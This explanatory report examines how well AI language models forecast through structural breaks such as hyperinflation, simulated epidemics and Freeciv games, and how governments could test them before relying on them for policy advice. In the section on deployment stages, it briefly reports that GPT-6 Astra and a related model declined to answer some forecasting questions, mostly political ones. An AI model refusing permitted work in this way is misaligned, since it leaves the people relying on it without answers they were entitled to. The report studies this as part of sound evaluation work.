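Forecasts made during hyperinflation show that a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it. Four models were asked what was happening in each country at the time, and 46 of their 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. While forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them. It still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

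### Newer models and a different result

Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also set most models to minimal reasoning for the epidemics and historical data, but that probably did not cause the result. Among 11 models that reasoned by default in the Freeciv test, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56, although with so few models it was not quite significant. Letting three strong models reason at length about 300 measles series changed the overall correlation by less than 0.03.

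Lee and colleagues published a redesigned ForecastBench-Sim in November 2026, with results for 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The reversal did not recur in these results. For numerical forecasts in Freeciv, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59, and it was positive at every distance up to 150 turns, the distance at which Merrill and colleagues had found −0.36. For simulated epidemics, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of +0.75.

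The new test differed in several ways that could explain this:

- The numerical Freeciv questions left out treasuries, which had shown the strongest reversal.
- The epidemic reports explained the disease model and gave its parameters.
- Each epidemic took place in a population of 5,000, so even a careless forecast of new infections had an obvious upper limit.
- The researchers scored each forecast against 1,000 replays and not a single outcome.

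These changes were made along with a switch to new models, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered. The May result is still a reason for caution about unlabeled, rapidly growing series, but it is no longer good evidence that stronger models generally make worse long-range forecasts.

In both studies, however, the upper quantiles tended to be too low. In the November Freeciv test, 55.8% of outcomes at 150 turns were above the models' 75% quantiles, when no more than 25% should have been. In Lee and colleagues' measles data, an average of 82.3% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead were above that quantile, and the share exceeded 25% for all 28 models. A health agency using these forecasts would usually have prepared for too small an epidemic, though the forecasts were occasionally impossibly high.

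Simple methods were also hard to beat. In Freeciv, a baseline that added the typical change in the other games to the current value had an excess error of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best language model. This comparison is partly unfair because the baseline used the outcomes of other games, while the models had only a report from turn 60. In the fairer epidemic comparison, a single-number forecast calculated from the equations and figures in the report beat 17 of the 24 models, so most models failed to use information they had been given.

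### Designing a planted break

The border example from the beginning can serve as a template. Monthly clashes average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and in some simulated worlds the average changes. A tester has to choose when it changes, by how much, for how long and with what warning. A test that uses only one option for each of these choices will reward forecasters for guessing the design.

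| Choice | Versions to mix | Problem with using only one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the forecast, after it, or never | If every break comes later, the test can't measure how quickly forecasters notice one |
| Size | Changes of 2, 6 and 12 clashes | Small breaks are nearly invisible and large ones are obvious |
| Direction | Up and down | A forecaster who always expects trouble will do well |
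| Permanence | Two months, a year, or permanent | Forecasters can learn to treat every jump as lasting |
| Warning signs | Some before a break, some before nothing | Forecasters can treat every sign as proof |

In the May study's epidemics, the models' data ended on day 60, and the earliest intervention came on day 70. The data could not reveal the intervention, so the experiment measured how models allow for a possible reversal, not how they detect one.

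Warning signs should have a known reliability. If a break follows reports of troop movements one time in five, the tester can see whether a forecaster gives the sign too much or too little weight. The signs should also appear among ordinary details, as they would in the news.

Because the tester wrote the rules, the tester can calculate the best forecast anyone could make from the available data. In the original example, where the average jumps from 10 to 16, the chance of a break is about 17% after one month with 15 clashes and about 80% after two such months. The best forecasts for the following month are therefore about 11 and 14.8. A forecaster still at 11 after the second month is updating too slowly, and one that jumps to 16 after the first is updating too quickly. With real crises, testers can only compare forecasters with hindsight or with one another.

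### No-break twins

Every simulated world with a break needs a twin that is identical until the break and then continues without it. If the break comes after the forecast, the forecaster would read the same report for both worlds, so the tester collects one forecast and scores it against both futures.

Suppose a disease is causing 100 cases a week and the number is growing fast. At the forecast date, there will be 800 cases a week if growth continues and 100 if transmission drops. The table gives the pinball loss for three forecasts of the 90% quantile.

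| 90% quantile | Growth continues (800) | Growth breaks (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 200 | 540 | 10 |
| Follows growth: 900 | 10 | 80 |
| Runaway: 1,000,000 | 99,920 | 99,990 |

In a test that includes only breaks, the cautious forecast beats the one that follows growth. When both twins are included, the forecast that follows growth has the lower expected loss unless the chance of a break is above 88%. The runaway forecast does very badly with or without a break. Testing on both twins can therefore distinguish a sensible bet on growth from a failure to extrapolate properly, which the May study could not do.

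As with real episodes, the tester has to choose a realistic probability of a break before running the test and weight the twins by that probability rather than equally.

When the break comes before the forecast, the twin worlds' reports differ, and the tester collects a forecast for each. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the forecaster responded to the new data. A forecaster that lowers its estimate in both worlds has probably just become more cautious.

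Lee and colleagues built twins of simulated epidemics. They saved the complete state of each simulated population on day 20, including its contacts and infections. They then ran it forward 1,000 times without a vaccine and 1,000 times at each of three levels of vaccination, using the same random seeds in every version. They also checked that the histories before vaccination were identical. Replacing the vaccine with a sudden rise or fall in transmission would turn the experiment into a test of planted breaks.

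### Running the test

Once the worlds exist, several precautions can keep the results from reflecting something other than forecasting skill:

1. Ask about the present state of the world first, to check that the forecaster understands the report.
2. Run many replays from each starting point, but count worlds and not replays as independent evidence.
3. Compare the results with a no-change baseline, a baseline from other simulated worlds and, where possible, the best forecast the available data allow.
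4. Try more than one wording and format.
5. Keep the worlds private and generate new ones for each round.

Prompt format can greatly affect scores. In a city simulator that Lee and colleagues also used, eight models' average excess log score on rare events was 0.241 when each prompt contained one question and 0.100 when it contained 50. This may be partly because some models copied the example probability in the instructions, 0.65. GPT-5 Mini gave that answer to 24.5% of the single questions.

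Replaying one world more times adds no new situations, just as asking more questions about one crisis adds none. The November study ran tens of thousands of replays, all from 27 worlds. When the researchers split the worlds into random halves, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both halves, with an average correlation of 0.94. This suggests that the ranking is reliable within these simulators.

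### From games to the world

A model may do well in a simulated world because it already knows how the software works. Lee and colleagues gave the 24 models 206 true-or-false statements about the city simulator's workings. Models that knew more made better forecasts of moderately likely events, with a correlation of 0.59 after accounting for general capability. For rare events, the correlation was weak (0.12). A tester can reduce this advantage by changing some of the game's rules without telling the forecaster.

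The rankings agree with some tests on real questions. The models' combined scores in the November study correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of this agreement may reflect general capability, since stronger models tend to do better on everything. After adjusting for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

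*CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark based on Freeciv, offers some further support. Its overall index follows real-world forecasting leaderboards more closely than it does a general measure of capability. But the comparison covers at most eleven models. Those leaderboards also average over all their questions, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a simulator predicts how forecasters behave at breaks.

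Simulated crises are also simpler than real ones. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while governments, traders and armies change their behavior in response to a crisis and to forecasts of it. Testers can only plant the kinds of breaks they think of, but a real break can introduce something missing from everyone's model, as COVID-19 did when governments around the world closed schools and borders.

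Simulations are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a forecaster is ready for a crisis. When a simulation reveals a specific failure, the tester can look for it in a complete historical record, as the researchers did with upper quantiles and measles. The tester can't check a good simulated score the same way, because the forecaster may still fail at a break the simulator cannot produce.

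## Deciding whether a forecaster is fit for policy advice

A forecaster is fit for policy advice if people make better decisions with its forecasts than without them. Accuracy matters only where it changes a decision, so a tester has to know which decisions the forecasts will inform.

### When a probability justifies action

The cost-loss model is the simplest way to connect forecasts to decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if a crisis comes. The government should act when

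probability of a crisis > cost / loss = 1/20 = 5%

If the true chance is 10% but the forecaster says 3%, the government does nothing, and its expected cost is 10% of 20, or 2. Acting would have cost 1. The forecast doubles the expected cost but adds only (0.03 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.005 to the expected Brier score. A forecast of 30% would add 0.04, about eight times as much, but would do no harm here because the government would still act.

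The two measures disagree because the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. A 3% forecast leads to the wrong decision only for thresholds between 3% and 10%, which is a small part of the range but includes this government's threshold.

The table applies the model to the three forecasters from the section on choosing breaks. Five of 100 months contain a crisis, and four of those five are among the 20 months with a warning sign.

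| Forecaster | Brier score | Total cost if the loss is 20 (threshold 5%) | Total cost if the loss is 4 (threshold 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.35 | 100 | 100 |
| Always 5% | 0.05 | 100 | 20 |
| 20% if flagged, 1.25% if not | 0.04 | 40 | 20 |

With a loss of 20, the alarmist is no worse than the forecaster who always says 5%, because paying for a precaution every month costs the government no more than letting all five crises happen. The third forecaster cuts the cost by 60%, although its Brier score is only slightly better than the second's. With a loss of 4, its warnings never reach the threshold, so they save nothing. Testers should therefore calculate costs at the user's threshold.

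In the model, the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would double to 10%. Setting the threshold therefore requires forecasting how much of the loss a policy would prevent, which is harder than forecasting whether a crisis will happen.

### What follows if we act and what follows because we act

Most benchmark questions are about whether something will happen. Policy questions are usually about what will happen if we act (conditional) or because we act (causal). A correct answer to a conditional question can be misleading when used to answer a causal one.

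FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI accident causing more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of advanced AI. The model gave 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. The model's explanation for the gap was that Congress would probably pass the law only after a severe shock, not that a pause would cause accidents.

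Similar reasoning applies to an invented example in which 10 of 100 countries have a banking panic. Governments offer emergency loans in 9 of the 10 countries with a panic and in 9 of the 90 without one. The table gives the chance that a major bank fails.

| | With loans | Without loans |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in a panic | 50% | 70% |
| Calm countries | 2% | 3% |
| All countries | 26% | 4% |

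The loans reduce the risk of bank failure both in countries with a panic and in those without, but banks fail far more often where governments lend, because governments mostly lend in panics. A forecaster who gives a 26% risk where governments lend and 4% where they don't will score very well on the conditional questions, yet a minister could conclude from those numbers that lending is dangerous. If all 100 countries offered loans, the average risk would be 6.8%, compared with 9.7% if none did.

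One remedy is to add conditions, such as asking about panics and calm countries separately. Alexander points out that an AI could do this for ten yes-or-no conditions at once, or 1,024 combinations. At least one company tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also can't correct for a condition that nobody thought to include.

FutureSearch instead tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. It says this works when one person supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant usually meets these conditions, but a law often doesn't, since many legislators decide on it and later ones can repeal it. FutureSearch sells the forecaster, and its post supports the method with examples of the forecaster's reasoning, not scores.

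A conditional forecast can still show that action is needed. Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that regulators step in when AI systems forecast a high enough risk of disaster if a company continues as planned. He acknowledges that such a forecast doesn't show which action would help.

### Policies that change the process

The Lucas critique makes causal forecasts harder still. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes.

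In the banking example, lending to every country reduces the average risk of failure to 6.8% only if banks behave as before. Banks that know a loan is coming may take more risks, and data from the old policy would not show this change. If the added risk-taking raises the chance of failure to 60% in panics and 6% in calm countries, the average becomes 11.4%, which is worse than offering no loans.

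A major policy change can itself be a structural break. A government seeking advice about such a change needs a forecaster that can handle breaks, even if conditions are otherwise stable.

Forecasts can also change behavior, and once people act on a forecast, testers can't judge it by the outcome alone. Harford notes that predictions are often an attempt to shape the future. If a forecast of an 80% chance of war leads a government to send troops who deter the attack, the forecaster gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though the warning was useful.

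### How well models answer these questions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Alexander heard this from people at the institute and gives no figures. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

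In the institute's November 2026 simulation study, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about the future of a Freeciv game, revealed one true fact about what happened later, and asked again. They calculated the correct new probability from the replays in which that fact was true. When the fact shifted the true probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, their new forecasts were no better than their old ones.

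Much of the damage came from the 56 cases, out of 400, in which the fact and the question were about the same data series. In the other 344, the new information helped slightly. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used rates from other games, although the models had no access to those games.

Replays can also measure causal effects. Lee and colleagues described using Freeciv this way in June, but the causal results they published in November come from their epidemic simulator. They told the models that a vaccine would reach 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better (correlation +0.67). These results are encouraging, but they cover only four simulated regions, and the models could read the disease's parameters in the report.

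The best real-world evidence comes from randomized trials. These assign treatment by chance, so a difference in results is likely to be the treatment's effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of recent economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, and asked them to predict the results. She used only findings released after each model's cutoff.

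GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the mean effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. For five of the six models tested, the 80% ranges contained 75% to 83% of results. The ranges also tended to be wider where errors were larger, so their width gave some indication of which effects were hard to predict.

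Models can therefore forecast some causal effects well. But Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast, and a few badly forecast papers account for much of the average error. A trial of a training program in one city also doesn't show what happens when every worker in the country has the same training. Such a trial largely avoids the problem that Lucas described.

Success in a game is even weaker evidence that a forecaster is fit to advise on policy. *CivWorldBench* warns that scores on its Freeciv benchmark do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

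### Three stages before deployment

Before a government relies on a forecaster, it should pass three stages, each of which can reveal problems that the others miss.

The first is a set of break tests, both historical and simulated, with pass marks fixed in advance. There are too few crises to rank two good forecasters, so the pass marks should be set to catch serious failures. For example, a forecaster could pass if no more than four of 20 independent outcomes fall outside its 90% ranges. A forecaster with accurate ranges would fail this test only about 4% of the time, while one whose 90% ranges contain just 60% of outcomes would pass about 5% of the time.

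Other pass marks should cover the total cost at the user's threshold, the false alarm rate and calibration. Calibration needs its own mark because the cost-loss model assumes the stated probability is accurate. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within one point of each other on an accuracy index, but their calibration errors were 0.110 and 0.058 respectively. GPT-6 Astra and a related model also declined to answer some questions, most of them political. A policy adviser can't skip political questions, so testers should report refusals and decide beforehand how to score them.

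The second stage is a period of live forecasts that nobody acts on, so the outcomes can't have leaked to the forecaster and the forecasts can't change the events they predict. The government's current advisers should answer the same questions at the same time. A few months of forecasts won't be enough to show whether a 5% forecast should have been 10%, but they can reveal large errors and practical faults such as missing data.

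When the event of interest is rare, Abaluck suggests getting more evidence by having the system also forecast related events that happen more often, such as security incidents short of a disaster. The system would have to perform well against human forecasters before regulators relied on it. Good results on minor incidents make the forecasts of disasters more credible, though they don't guarantee good calibration on extreme outcomes.

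The third stage is a stress set of conditional questions about crises that have not happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes one method, in which experts build simple networks of linked questions. A tree about the border clashes might start with whether they exceed 14 for two months in a row, followed by questions about troop movements, sanctions and war under each answer.

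Most of the conditions will never come true, so the tester can't score most of the answers. But experts can check the reasoning, and the tester can look for contradictions. If a condition does come true, the tester can score the answers that depend on it as ordinary forecasts.

Evaluators should rerun at least the break tests and the stress set on any new version of the underlying model. More capable models don't always forecast better; in the first Freeciv study, stronger models extrapolated growth too far.

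### Signs of brittleness

A forecaster can do well enough on average to pass and still show signs that it will fail at a break, such as slow updating after a crisis begins. Alexander Denev, whose company sells a rival forecasting model, argues in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* that language models can't really adapt when old data stop being relevant. His 2025 tests used numerical series. GPT-5's quick response to inflation news in April 2026 is a counterexample, so testers should measure the delay for each system. They could count the days from the first public evidence of a change until the forecast has moved halfway to its later level.

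Another bad sign is a forecast range that stays narrow while warning indicators are moving. In Lee and colleagues' Freeciv test, the models' 90% ranges contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes. Ranges can miss because they are too narrow or in the wrong place, so the tester should compare their width before and after an indicator crosses its threshold. If uncertainty has clearly grown but the range has not widened, the forecaster is probably not responding to the indicator.

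Contradictory answers are easier to find, because the tester doesn't need to know the outcome. The chance of a war by December can't be lower than the chance of one by June. Conditional answers also have to agree with the overall forecast. In FutureSearch's example, the overall chance of an accident must be

0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% = 8.8%

If Claude gave 20% when asked without the condition, at least one of its answers would be wrong. De Neufville says AI systems still sometimes apply probability incorrectly. Testers should also ask the same question more than once. When Vivalt did this, GPT-5.1's forecasts changed by 0.040 standard deviations on average and GPT-6 Astra's by 0.011. Passing these checks is not enough, because a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

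The last sign is that several systems make the same error. Many forecasting products use the same few base models, so asking five systems may be less safe than a government expects. If five equally accurate systems have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by only 16%, compared with 64% at a correlation of 0.2.

Using models from different developers helps only if the models make different mistakes. In Freeciv, all 24 models gave probabilities that were too low, on average, for moderately likely events. Testers should therefore measure how closely the models' errors match during breaks, instead of counting the models.

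### Monitoring and falling back

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will stay reliable. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which studies how to combine language models with other forecasts, warns that past competence may not last and that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

The forecast breakdown test can detect that errors have grown, but only after outcomes are known. If most questions take a year to resolve, the warning will come too late. The system should therefore also answer a regular set of questions that resolve within a week or two.

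Users can monitor current conditions as well as forecast errors. Jeff Shen of the investment firm BlackRock describes a system that compares 300 market variables with their past values to judge how closely today's markets resemble earlier periods. If no earlier period is similar, forecasts based on historical data deserve less trust, even if they have been accurate so far.

Any monitor will sometimes give false alarms. If it has a 5% chance of one each month, there is a 71% chance of at least one in two years. The first response should therefore be mild. A government could agree on rules like these beforehand:

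| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A warning indicator passes its set level | Widen the ranges and update the forecasts more often |
| Errors on the short-term questions stay above a set limit | Human forecasters take over that type of question |
| Systems with different base models disagree by more than 20 points | People review the evidence before anyone uses the forecast |
| The system refuses or contradicts itself | Use the human forecast |

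Widening a forecast's range can change the decision. In the border example, a forecast with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 implies a 2.3% chance of more than 14 clashes. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 16%, past a 5% threshold. The rule should state how far to widen the ranges, and testers should check how many false alarms that would have caused in the past.

Switching to human forecasters isn't automatically safe either, since economists missed most recessions at the same stage. The human team should take the same break tests and keep forecasting while the AI is in use, or it may be out of practice when it has to take over. The rules should also include a condition for reinstating the AI, such as meeting its pass marks again on a set number of resolved questions.

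Judging whether a forecaster is fit for policy advice requires a log of each forecast. The log should record the time, the exact version of the system, its instructions, the evidence it read, and the full probability or range it gave. It should also record what the government did, so that a later reader can distinguish a false alarm from a successful warning.

A forecasting question must be precise enough to score. For conditional forecasts, Abaluck would specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the area covered, and the causal role of the forecast's subject. He would also require sealed records of the forecasters' explanations, which regulators could review.

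### What governments use now

Public examples from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve weather, data analysis and planning. *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Britain's Foreign Office and Met Office will work together on AI weather forecasts to help countries prepare for extreme weather. *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* (2026) describes an AI-enabled platform that gives UK departments shared data on supply chain risks. The platform supports analysis but does not provide probabilities for future events.

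Other documents discuss what governments might do. The Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* describes three possible futures for UK government analysts, including one in which AI predicts policy outcomes for ministers. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), also from the UK government, gives policymakers five scenarios for testing their assumptions. In the United States, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) advises intelligence analysts on combining forecasting with their existing methods.

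These examples don't show that governments use AI probabilities to decide policy, although some may do so without publishing it. RAND has closed its Forecasting Initiative, which scored human forecasts on policy questions. RAND (2025) had wanted it to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on such questions. The initiative left an archive of 298 scored questions, including how the crowd's forecasts changed over time. A government could model its own logs on this archive.

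### Whether governments should wait

Good Judgment argues that the best approach is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other." Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, says machines look backward by definition when data are sparse and conditions are changing. The company also says that in its trials, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context. People also look backward at breaks, but the point about questions is important because an accurate answer to the wrong question is of little use to a minister.

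People using AI could plausibly forecast better than either alone if the two make different mistakes and people know when to rely on the AI and when to rely on their own judgment. This needs testing, which a government could do during the live period by assigning questions at random to people, to AI, and to people using AI, then comparing the results.

Alexander argues for using AI forecasts widely now. A team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so few institutions consult one, while an AI can answer an ordinary question in minutes. He hopes that parts of government will use AI forecasts too. But when two AI systems put the chance of a US-China AI treaty that his movement supports at 1% and 2.2%, Alexander did not change course, because he judged the question too unlike those on which AI forecasters have been shown to do well. A minister could dismiss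 any unwelcome forecast on the same grounds, which is a good reason to decide in advance which types of question the system can answer.

Supporters of wider use can also reply that AI forecasters should be compared with the advice governments get now, which is rarely scored. Vivalt makes a similar argument about treatment effects, saying that where no trial exists, an AI only has to beat human guesses. That may not be hard. Harford recalls Tetlock's 2005 finding that political experts were barely better at prediction than chimps throwing darts. Experts may also not want to be scored, since a track record can threaten powerful people, as *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* points out.

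This is the right comparison for deciding whether to use a system, but advisers do more than predict. De Neufville notes that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that. Harford argues that working through a forecast together is valuable in itself. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants AI predictions to inform her up to the point of decision but no further, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*.

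If advisers won't state probabilities, a tester can still compare them with an AI by asking both which precautions they would take. Under the cost-loss model, the total for each is the cost of every precaution they recommended plus the losses from every crisis for which they recommended none.
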